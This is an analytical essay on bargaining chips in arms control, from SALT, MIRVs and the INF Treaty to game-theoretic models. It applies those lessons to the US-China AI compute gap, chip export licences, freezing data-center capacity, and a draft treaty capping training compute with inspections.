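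The United States therefore gave up ten sites that Congress would probably not have funded, and the Soviets gave up any nationwide defense. A companion agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Scoville (1977), in *The Politics of Achieving Meaningful Arms Control*, thought Moscow gave up little in the freeze, because it had apparently built as many land-based missiles as it wanted. According to Scoville, Nixon reportedly backed a faster submarine program to win the Joint Chiefs of Staff's support for the treaty.

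Cooper credits American programs with changing the Soviets' position, since they signed less than five years after refusing even to discuss the subject. Woolf (2020), in *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization*, doubts this, arguing that Soviet leaders probably knew how weak support for Safeguard was and may have had their own worries about the cost and feasibility of missile defense. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, explains the 1972 agreements by interests the two powers shared, such as containing restless allies and keeping their dominance over other countries.

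The dates support a modest version of Cooper's argument. The vote of August 1969 may have helped, since the Soviets accepted low limits eight months later. The money voted in 1970 is harder to defend. Moscow had agreed in principle by then, and after two more years of funding the Americans got roughly the terms they had proposed that April. Nor did Safeguard get them an unequal ratio like the one Hughes had got from Japan.

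### Multiple warheads outlive the bargain

A missile with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRVs, carries several warheads and can aim each at a different target. The United States developed MIRVs to overwhelm Soviet missile defenses and began deploying them in 1970, about five years before the Soviets could.

The two sides might have banned MIRVs early in SALT. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told Nixon in November 1969 that MIRVs were about 70 percent of the issue. Nitze had previously favoured a ban, but at a White House meeting in March 1970 he said the United States needed MIRVs because the Soviets would build them. He had also lost confidence in inspections after a Soviet negotiator explained that a country could replace MIRVs with single warheads just before the inspectors arrived.

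Hayes thinks the United States lost the chance of a ban because testing and deployment continued during the talks. Satellites and other remote monitoring could detect tests of the new warheads, but not how many warheads a deployed missile carried. Once the Americans had finished testing, the Soviets would not accept a ban because they could not have checked American compliance.

The ABM Treaty then removed the original reason for MIRVs by limiting the defenses they were meant to overwhelm. According to Scoville, the Defense Department now justified them as bargaining chips that would persuade the Soviets to agree to a ban. Instead, the Vladivostok accord of November 1974 allowed each country 1,320 missiles and bombers with multiple warheads. This left both countries room to build, since the Soviets had not deployed any at the time and the Americans still had only about 1,000 in early 1977.

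The United States got no Soviet cuts in exchange for its MIRVs, and its lead was temporary. Soviet missiles were larger and could eventually carry more warheads. By 1975 the Soviets were deploying the SS-18, which could threaten American missiles in their silos. Nitze had foreseen in 1969 that the Soviets would catch up. A ban would have had to come before then, while the Americans were ahead and least willing to accept one.

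The long-range cruise missile had a similar history. Laird began developing a submarine-launched version right after the 1972 agreements, which did not prohibit it. Kissinger supported the program as a bargaining chip for the next round of talks and, according to Scoville, was surprised that the Pentagon would "fall in love" with the weapon. By 1977 the armed services did not want to count cruise missiles under the Vladivostok ceilings, and Scoville considered the missiles the main obstacle to a new agreement.

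### The missiles in Europe

In 1976 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that carried three warheads and could hit Western Europe from Soviet territory. NATO had no comparable missile in Europe. If the Soviets used SS-20s, the United States might have had to respond with long-range weapons, which would invite an attack on its own cities. Some European governments doubted that it would take that risk.

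On 12 December 1979 NATO ministers decided to deploy almost 600 American missiles in Europe from 1983, and offered to negotiate limits in the meantime. This became known as the dual-track decision. Woolf notes that NATO said it needed to modernize its forces even if Moscow agreed to limit the SS-20, so the missiles were not purely bargaining chips.

In November 1981 President Ronald Reagan offered to cancel the deployment of American missiles if the Soviets eliminated their intermediate-range missiles. The Soviets refused and encouraged the large protest movement in Western Europe, which might have stopped the deployment without any Soviet concession. They walked out of the talks when the first American missiles arrived in late 1983, but agreed in January 1985 to return. Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader that March, and between October 1986 and June 1987 he gradually came to accept a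 worldwide ban on the missiles.

Gorbachev and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The Soviets destroyed about 1,750 missiles and the Americans 846. One American official told Cooper that the Americans got far more than they ever expected.

Woolf gives at least as much credit to Gorbachev as to the deployment, because he wanted to reform the Soviet Union and reduce the burden of arms. She points out that the Soviets immediately responded to the deployment by leaving the talks. Cooper replies that two months before Gorbachev took power, the Soviets had agreed to return.

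The American missile deployment is a good explanation for the Soviet return to the talks, since it had ended Moscow's hope that protesters would stop the missiles. The change in Soviet leadership helps explain the later agreement, since the talks made little progress until 1986 and an older leadership might have held out for much better terms. Reagan had offered nearly the same exchange in 1981, and the Soviet Union had refused. By 1987 the American missiles were in place and the Soviet Union had a new leader, so there is no way to tell from the history whether either change alone would have been enough. Still, it is hard to see what else the United States could have offered for 1,750 Soviet missiles if NATO had abandoned its own.

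### When a threat to build can work

The economist Thomas Schelling, a founder of arms control theory, offered a way to sort such cases in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Arms-Control Proposals* (1975). He considered two countries that must each decide whether to have a particular weapon. The prospects for an agreement depend on how each government ranks the four possible outcomes. If each wants the weapon only when the other has it, they may need little more than reassurance. If each wants it whatever the other does, but both would rather that neither had it than that both did, they need an agreement they can enforce.

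A bargaining chip is most useful when the two governments rank the outcomes differently. In this illustration, 4 is a country's best outcome and 1 is its worst.

| | B does not build | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A does not build | A: 4, B: 3 | A: 2, B: 4 |
| A builds | A: 3, B: 1 | A: 1, B: 2 |

Country A would rather not build whatever B does, perhaps because the weapon costs more than it is worth, while Country B would rather build whatever A does. Without a negotiation, only B builds. But suppose A threatens to build unless B stops. If B believes the threat, it has to choose between both countries building, which it ranks at 2, and neither building, which it ranks higher, at 3. B therefore stops, and A gets its best outcome by threatening to build a weapon it did not want.

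A's threat to build is weak because A does better by backing down if B builds anyway. A therefore has to hide its ranking or commit itself in advance. Many senators ranked Safeguard much as A does here, and said so publicly. NATO was in a stronger position because it preferred having its own missiles to facing the SS-20 without them. Swapping A's 1 and 2 in the table represents this preference, and A would then rather carry out its threat than back down if B builds.

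MIRVs fail as a bargaining chip for a different reason. By March 1970, Nitze thought the United States would be better off if both it and the Soviet Union had them than if neither did, and a government that held this view would have no reason to accept a ban.

Kydd (2000), in *Arms races and arms control*, modeled what he called the hawk perspective, which game theorists had largely neglected. In his model, a country builds weapons to show its rival that it will outspend them. The rival doesn't know how long the country can keep building, and weapons are better evidence of that than a speech.

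Starting a weapons program is convincing evidence that a country can outspend its rival only if a financially weaker country could not afford to do the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival will make a concession worth 20 to a country it believes it cannot outspend. Starting a large program costs a rich country 10 and a financially strained one 30. Only the rich country gains by starting, so the rival can infer that any country that starts is rich. If the program costs the strained country just 15, both countries gain by starting, and the rival cannot tell which is rich. A single year's appropriation, or research on a weapon that may never enter production, usually costs little enough that a strained country would fund it too.

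In 2020 Marshall Billingslea, President Trump's arms control envoy, said of Russia and China that "we know how to spend the adversary into oblivion". Woolf objected that a large economy shows what a country could spend, but American voters might not agree to spend it. British ministers had faced the same uncertainty about Congress in 1921.

Kydd's model also covers only one period, as Fearon (2011) observes in *Arming and Arms Races*, whereas real weapons accumulate over time. In Fearon's own model, two equal countries may build until neither could gain enough of an advantage from a sudden burst of construction, and then stop. The race then ends without a bargain, at a higher level of arms than before.

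### Bargaining chips and the demand for equality

Hayes argued that bargaining chips would prevent arms reductions if both countries also insisted on equality, as the United States did in the 1970s. In his account, a government has to fund a new weapon steadily and defend it in public to make it a believable chip, which creates officials, contractors and voters who want to keep it. The rival cannot trade a useful weapon for the new one without falling below equality, so it prepares a chip of its own. The negotiators then agree to cancel both chips and leave existing forces unchanged.

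Suppose two countries have 100 missiles each, and each starts building 20 more as bargaining chips. If they trade away all the new missiles, they only return to 100 each. If the agreement leaves out half of the new missiles, as SALT left out MIRVs, each country ends up with 110.

Hayes considered the Washington treaty a trade of this kind, "a deal where no one gave up very much". Congress was unlikely to fund the American program at close to its wartime level. Britain was short of money and mostly scrapped ships that technology had made obsolete. He wrote that Japan accepted a limit well above its existing fleet that it would not have reached for many years.

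He was largely right about the United States, but he left out the four battlecruisers Britain ordered and then cancelled. His account of Japan is wrong, because the treaty's ceiling was only slightly above the fleet Japan kept.

The Washington conference also shows that bargaining chips and a demand for equality do not always prevent arms reductions. Britain and the United States agreed on equal fleets and still scrapped many existing ships. The main difference from SALT was probably speed. The governments in Washington signed within three months, before their building programs could gain many more supporters, whereas weapons testing and deployment continued for years during SALT.

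Robert Bresler and Robert Gray also criticized the tactic in *The Bargaining Chip and SALT* (Political Science Quarterly, 1977). Hayes and Scoville both recommended unilateral restraint instead. Scoville's best examples were President Kennedy's halt to atmospheric nuclear tests, followed within months by a test ban treaty, and Nixon's 1969 decision to end the American biological weapons program, three years before an international ban. Britain's restraint in 1919 had no such result. Restraint is more likely to work with weapons that neither side much wants.

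### Cooper's case for racing from behind

Cooper drew the opposite lesson from the Cold War. In 2025 he argued that Russia and China had been enlarging their nuclear forces for more than a decade while the United States mostly replaced old weapons with similar ones. In his view, neither Russia nor China had much reason to negotiate, because each was getting what it wanted without an agreement. He proposed a limited American buildup and an offer of a treaty setting equal limits for the three countries at or below current American levels.

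Cooper's conditions are strict. The United States should add weapons only where it is behind, keep the cost down and state that it is not seeking superiority. It should publish detailed treaty proposals before or alongside the new programs, so that supporters of arms control have a reason to trust it. It must also be willing to build what it threatens to build, and it must accept rough equality with each rival. If Washington decides it needs as many weapons as Russia and China combined, Cooper says, "arms control is off the table". Such a requirement would be a nuclear version of the two-power standard Britain gave up after the First World War.

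He timed the first step for February 2026, when New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, was due to expire. The United States would then add 25 to 50 warheads to existing missiles and prepare to add many more if Russia exceeded the old limits. He suggested that the United States also start expanding once China came within perhaps 500 to 700 weapons of parity. Other steps included a sea-launched nuclear cruise missile, which the United States was already developing, and a study of a new heavy missile, which he admitted would be "hugely expensive".

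Critics had already attacked this approach. In a 2022 review of an earlier book by Cooper, the disarmament scholar Nancy Gallagher warned that it implied a drive to regain superiority in every important weapon. Cooper responded by confining the buildup to areas where the United States was behind. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association argued in 2024 that if Russia and the United States exceeded the New START limits, China would be tempted to build faster. Cooper replied that China was probably already building about as fast as it could.

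Woolf's objection is harder for Cooper to answer because it concerns his evidence. Besides the ABM and INF treaties, Cooper relies on START, the 1991 treaty that reduced long-range weapons. Woolf points out that American defense spending rose by 34 percent between 1981 and 1986 without any progress in the START talks, and that the talks took nine years. The Reagan administration defended its new MX missile as a bargaining chip, yet the treaty did not restrict the program. Cooper counters that the United States built fewer MX missiles than planned and cancelled two mobile systems, but he concedes that his case is circumstantial.

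New START's expiry in February 2026 removed the legal obstacle to Cooper's first step and made Kimball's warning more pressing. It also left Cooper's plan without a dependable way to tell when Russia had crossed his line. Russia had suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023 and refused inspections, so the United States would have to rely on its own intelligence. Rivals would also find a few dozen extra warheads inside existing missiles much harder to see than a battleship that spent years on a slipway. The Americans would have to announce the warheads, and Moscow and Beijing would have to decide how seriously to take the announcement.

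China is the hardest part of the plan. Cooper estimates China is at least a decade from matching the number of weapons the United States now deploys. An equal limit near that number would allow China to keep building for years, much as the Vladivostok ceiling did for the Soviets. A much lower limit would require deep American and Russian cuts. A freeze at existing strength, like the one Hughes proposed in 1921, would leave China permanently behind. China has said it will not join such talks while its forces are far smaller than those of the other two countries.

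## AI compute buildouts as leverage for agreed limits

No government has yet offered to give up AI computing capacity in return for limits on a rival's. The United States has roughly six to nine times as much capacity as China, and some Americans think this lead could help persuade China to accept an agreement. But private companies own much of the American capacity and earn money from it, and a freeze at present levels would leave China much further behind than the Washington treaty left Japan. The US government has bargained more actively with permission to buy AI processors, but mostly for money and minerals rather than limits on AI.

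### How much compute each country has

Compute is the computing capacity that companies use to train and run AI systems. Most of it comes from AI processors, which are chips specialized for the huge number of simple calculations that AI requires. Companies install thousands of these chips in data centers, which have the power, cooling and network equipment they need to work together. Training a new model can occupy a large data center for months, and running the finished model for users also takes compute.

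Nearly all advanced AI processors pass through Taiwan for packaging, a late step in manufacturing, so customs records show roughly who is buying them. According to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), the research group Epoch AI used these records to estimate that the United States had acquired 72 percent of the world's new AI compute since 2022, and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. By the same estimate, China had about 10 percent of the world's compute but 18 percent of its AI processors, because Chinese companies rely more on weaker processors and American export controls restrict sales of the best ones.

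These shares imply an American lead of about seven to one. Dan Wang's article *America and China*, published by Freedom Frequency in November 2026, gives the same figure. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) puts the lead at nine to one, while Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, starts from about six to one. Rhodium's figure may be lower because it compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad.

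Purchases are also a rough guide to what is under construction, since companies buy processors mainly for data centers about to open. The rising American share suggests the lead is still growing. Rhodium expects the lead to reach either seven or twelve to one in 2027, depending on how strictly Washington controls exports. Individual sites differ even more. Cottier estimates in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

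The gap between the two countries' best AI models is much narrower. Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a Stanford report that found a performance gap of only 2.7 percent. China has come close with a fraction of the compute, so compute measures strength in AI less reliably than tonnage measured strength at sea.

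### Who would use the lead to get an agreement

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing the automation of AI research if necessary. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They did not propose building more data centers as bargaining chips. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts favored a deal like those on nuclear weapons, with verification and limits on both sides.

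That September, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the speed of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought all this was possible without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". In a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a pause infeasible and undesirable. He again wanted Washington to pursue coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

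Amodei would therefore slow the development of new models but keep the American advantage in compute. Parrack argues that this advantage allows the United States to slow down, because compute is increasingly replacing the work of AI researchers and a country with nine times as much can run far more experiments. He considers several ways this could go wrong. China might pool its compute while American companies kept theirs separate, export controls might fail, or the United States might lose its lead by accident.

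Other supporters want the lead for the influence it brings. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Compute Coalition* that democracies have a narrow window to pull ahead and that AI infrastructure will shape the balance of power. Anthropic similarly argues, in a paper on two possible outcomes for 2028, that democracies must lead so that they can shape the rules for AI. Such a lead may make a rival more willing to accept those rules, but it is a bargaining chip only if its owner is prepared to give some of it up.

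Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, come closer to the bargaining-chip argument. They think China will reject any deal that puts it "permanently in second place", so the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. In effect, Washington would offer to ease its pressure in return for Chinese restraint. Cooper's plan for nuclear weapons also combines a threat with an offer, but he would build only where the United States is behind, and it is ahead in compute.

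### Why Beijing and others object

In mid-September, shortly before a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, both governments rejected a slowdown, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry called the American debate "fear-mongering". Ma Jihua, a telecom expert, told Qi that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running".

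*美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), develops this objection. It notes that Amodei compared a speed limit on AI to the American-Soviet arms talks, and takes his reasoning to be that the United States can slow down a little as long as China does not narrow the gap. If an agreement relied on model testing and compute monitoring, American industry standards could become international rules that restrict China's efforts to catch up.

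The Cold War precedent may put Chinese officials off. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American visitor to Beijing recalls reminding a Chinese counterpart how long Washington and Moscow had taken to coordinate on nuclear weapons. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

Public statements before a summit are weak evidence of what a government would accept in private. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) think Beijing's refusal probably reflects current relations with Washington and may change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. In that case, China would join the talks because it feared the technology, and American data centers would have had little influence on its decision.

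Some critics worry that seeking a large lead would make the rivalry more dangerous. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if the Americans gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticizes the assumption, behind American export controls, that whoever reaches the most advanced AI first will win.

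*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, describes how rivals might react to any country's aggressive bid for dominance in AI. As Fujimoto and Benz (2026) summarize it in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, the rivals would respond with preventive sabotage. The threat is meant to deter such bids, much as the prospect of retaliation deters a nuclear attack.

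Sabotage would weaken the leader's bargaining position. In the earlier example, the finished squadron was worth 40 to country A and would cost another 30 to complete, so A gained 10 by finishing. If country B had a 30 percent chance of wrecking it, the expected value would fall to 28, and A would expect to lose 2 by continuing. A would then accept limits in return for much less. But B would have to carry out the sabotage without starting a war, and A might respond by building faster or hiding its sites.

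A third group would seek limits before anyone builds a bigger lead. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that racing poses greater risks than an agreement that gives up the American lead. They also expect limits to become harder to enforce as AI processors spread and more manufacturers learn to make them. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, the Center for American Progress urges both governments to begin with shared research and a common definition of urgent safety concerns.

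The United States could also slow down alone, as Britain did with its battlecruisers after the First World War. The Substack article *America First* raises this possibility, arguing that only American companies can produce the most advanced models. Scher and colleagues doubt that slowing down alone would achieve much, since they estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

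### What China could gain by waiting

Japan accepted a limit of 60 percent of American capital-ship tonnage partly because its leaders expected to do worse in a building race. Rhodium's projections help show whether China has a similar reason to accept a freeze. In the open-access case, Washington takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese firms rent compute from American companies. In the strict case, it restricts rentals, stops smuggling and withdraws licences for advanced processors.

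| Case | American compute relative to Chinese | Chinese compute as a share of American |
|---|---|---|
| Rhodium's starting gap | 6 times | 17% |
| 2030, open access, strong Chinese production | 3 times | 33% |
| 2030, open access, weak Chinese production | 5 times | 20% |
| 2030, strict controls, strong Chinese production | 5 times | 20% |
| 2030, strict controls, weak Chinese production | 17 times | 6% |

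With open access, China would do better by waiting in both cases, so on this measure it would gain nothing from a freeze at 17 percent. Under strict controls, its share would rise to 20 percent if its own factories did well and fall to 6 percent if they did badly. China would then expect to do better by waiting only if it thought their chance of success was above about 76 percent.

This calculation suggests that American leverage depends more on export controls than on the number of data centers the United States builds. But it considers only China's share of compute in 2030. A Chinese government confident in its engineers might care more about its share in 2035, and one worried about losing control of AI might accept a freeze on worse terms. Katō had trouble defending 60 percent in Japan, and China's leaders might refuse 17 percent, whatever they expected without a freeze, because they could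 not defend it at home.

Strict controls would also have drawbacks. Rhodium thinks fear of Chinese retaliation will help keep the United States from fully committing to either approach. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued that tighter controls would speed up China's efforts to make its own processors. If he was right, controls would make strong Chinese production more likely and so weaken the threat they were meant to create.

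### Export licences as a separate bargaining chip

A government that trades away a battleship promises to stop building it, whereas one that grants an export licence lets its rival buy something. The American government can also trade licences more easily than data centers, because it issues the licences but companies decide what to build.

In 2025 the US government began granting export licences for AI chips in exchange for a share of sales. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) describes an August deal that let Nvidia and AMD resume selling certain AI processors to China if they paid the US Treasury 15 percent of the revenue, down from the 20 percent Trump had first asked for. In December he approved sales of more powerful processors for a 25 percent share, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025).

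The sellers were to pay these shares, so they were not a concession by the Chinese government. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) argued that the United States was getting little in return for processors that China did not want. According to FDD, a Washington research institute, Chinese authorities reportedly planned to limit some purchases and exclude the processors from subsidy programs.

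A bargain of 30 October 2025 was closer to arms control. The United States suspended a rule that would have extended export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies, and China paused its new export restrictions on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025) calls this a "freeze-for-freeze" agreement, though neither country accepted any limit on AI.

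Chinese companies want better processors. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* reports that Liang Wenfeng, the head of the AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been its problem, but that bans on processor shipments were. An executive at the Chinese technology company Tencent also called limited computing resources its most severe problem. But Beijing wants to build a domestic industry and has been willing to make companies wait. A threat to withhold processors therefore puts more pressure on Chinese companies than on the government that would have to sign an agreement.

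In November 2026 the US Commerce Department closed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent American compute in overseas data centers. Rhodium notes that it did so days before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen. Washington could later offer to relax the new rule in return for concessions. But export licenses give the United States less leverage once they are used, because it can threaten to stop future sales but cannot easily take back processors that Chinese companies already have.

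### Data centers that earn money

None of Hughes's fifteen unfinished warships could have gone to sea, but a company can start using the first part of a large data center while builders finish the rest. The American buildout has therefore already produced working capacity.

That capacity also becomes outdated much faster than a battle fleet did. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that it has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If this continues, today's processors will provide only about 30 percent of next year's total. Giving up old processors would be a small concession, like scrapping pre-dreadnoughts, and most of the bargaining would concern capacity companies have not yet installed.

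Companies, their investors and their customers pay for the buildout, so it does not require an annual vote in Congress. Fujimoto and Benz point to private ownership as an important difference from nuclear weapons, which governments developed. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei called for slower progress, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential $30 trillion market.

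Unlike a battleship, which cost money every year it was in service, a busy data center earns money. In the earlier example, when the squadron was worth 90 to country A, country B could not offer enough to stop A from building it. The same may be true of data centers. American negotiators would have to ask for a great deal in return for closing them, and the government would probably face demands for compensation.

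The US government has some control over what companies do with their compute. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two of its most advanced models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls. Making several companies dismantle equipment they had paid for would be much harder, so an agreement that restricted how they used it might be easier to carry out.

Investors and local voters may also stop some data centers from opening. Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) that Americans voted against data centers almost everywhere they were on the ballot that November. AI shares fell sharply that autumn. In *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), Reuters attributed part of the drop to doubts about financing, returns on AI spending and future data center construction.

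These doubts resemble those about Congress in 1921, but are less likely to stop the whole program. The ballot measures were local, and a company that loses a site in one state can look for another. A long fall in share prices would be more serious, because it would make money scarcer for everyone at once. Chinese officials can follow both in the press, as British officials could follow the votes on the 1916 program.

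So far, Chinese commentators seem more doubtful that the Americans would ever stop building than that they will continue. Ma predicted that no company would slow down. Hughes made his promise to stop believable by naming the ships he would scrap. An American president could not make a similar offer about private data centers without new laws or the companies' agreement.

The buildout has not led to any limits on Chinese AI. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed White House steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could be useful in a crisis, but it would not limit what either country builds.

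### A stop-now rule for data centers

Hughes's rule of stopping construction and basing limits on existing strength would be hard to apply to compute, because the result depends on what counts as existing strength. Suppose country A has 70 units of compute in operation and 60 under construction, which are half complete on average. Country B has 10 units in operation and 30 under construction, which are one-third complete. The ratio of A's compute to B's is 7 to 1 if only operating compute counts, 5 to 1 if unfinished compute counts in proportion to how much is complete, and 3.25 to 1 if it counts in full.

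| What counts | Country A | Country B | B as a share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating sites only | 70 | 10 | 14% |
| Operating sites, plus the completed share of the others | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Operating sites, plus the full capacity of the others | 130 | 40 | 31% |

A would want to count only sites in operation. B would want to include every site under construction, because it has little in operation and more to gain from its plans. In 1921, by contrast, the stronger economy, the United States, wanted credit for unfinished work. Even the count most favorable to B would give it only about half the 60 percent ratio that Japan accepted.

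An announced cutoff would also make both countries build faster. If they agree in January to count only sites operating on 1 July, A might rush another 20 units into service and B another 10. The agreement would then freeze the total at 110 units instead of 80, and B's share would rise to 22 percent. Japan had a similar reason to hurry the *Mutsu*, but data centers that can open in stages offer many more chances to add capacity before the cutoff.

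Hughes limited the problem with surprise and a short conference. A negotiation over compute would have to be quick too. The Washington talks took 86 days. If global compute capacity grew by a factor of 3.3 a year, it would increase by about a third in that time. The first American-Soviet arms talks took two and a half years, long enough for a twentyfold increase at the same rate.

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the compute sold each quarter has multiplied by about 2.5 each year since 2024. Growth may already be slowing, but at that rate total capacity would rise by about a quarter during a conference as long as Washington's, and tenfold during one as long as the first arms talks. A ceiling that seemed high when the talks began could be far below existing capacity when they ended.

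Even under a strict freeze on hardware, existing hardware could do more over time. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, raw compute grew 2.6×, while the capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) grew 4.6×. This implies that each unit of compute did about 77 percent more useful work than a year earlier. Some of this gain may have come from better processors, which a freeze would stop, but software would continue to become more efficient. The Washington treaty's negotiators faced a milder version of this problem and restricted how much navies could modernize their old ships.

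### Limiting what companies do with compute

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, want to stop anyone from creating superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at all mental tasks, until it is safe. Their proposal's main limits apply to the amount of computation used to train a model, and it doesn't set a ratio between countries. Their draft cites the Washington treaty's list of named ships, and a compute treaty could also list large data centers in this way.

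They measure this in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of AI training. The limits are the same for every country:

| Activity | Rule in the draft agreement |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |
| Keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 processors together | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

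The upper limit is low, at about a quarter of the computation that the authors estimate went into training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025. They chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better algorithms get more out of the same computation every year. For the same reason they would restrict some AI research, which is much more intrusive than anything in the naval treaty.

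Sixteen Nvidia H100 processors cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, together they would need about two years to reach the upper training limit but only a week to reach the lower one. The hardware rule would therefore slow any secret attempt to break the main ban with one small group of processors, but it would do much less to stop unapproved training between the two limits.

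Companies could keep running existing models, so they would retain some of their data center revenue. This makes the proposal easier to accept than one that required them to scrap their processors. The United States would still give up more, since it would lose most of the benefit of its lead in training new models. The authors acknowledge this and say that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

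The agreement would also need far more inspection than the Washington treaty did. Outsiders can see a large data center as easily as a battleship, but they cannot tell from its roof or its electricity use whether it is training a prohibited model or serving customers. Satellite images in the 1970s similarly could not show whether a missile carried multiple warheads.

Scher and colleagues would find existing processors through sales records, mandatory reports, intelligence work and inspections, and would track new ones from the factories. Inspectors would at first have continuous access to the processors, though tamper-resistant devices built into the hardware might later do some of the inspectors' work. Leicht and Singer caution that verification science is still young and that the technical possibilities aren't yet clear.

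Baker (2023) is more optimistic in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, if governments prepare. Countries might hesitate to disclose where their data centers are, but the United States and the Soviet Union shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. The strongest nuclear inspection systems have had no known major failures, but weaker early systems repeatedly missed secret facilities, and Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections.

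Baker recommends starting with a limited inspection system that governments can strengthen quickly once they want a serious agreement. They could begin before agreeing on a ratio or giving up any data centers. If they wait until a treaty is close, they may have many more processors to find.
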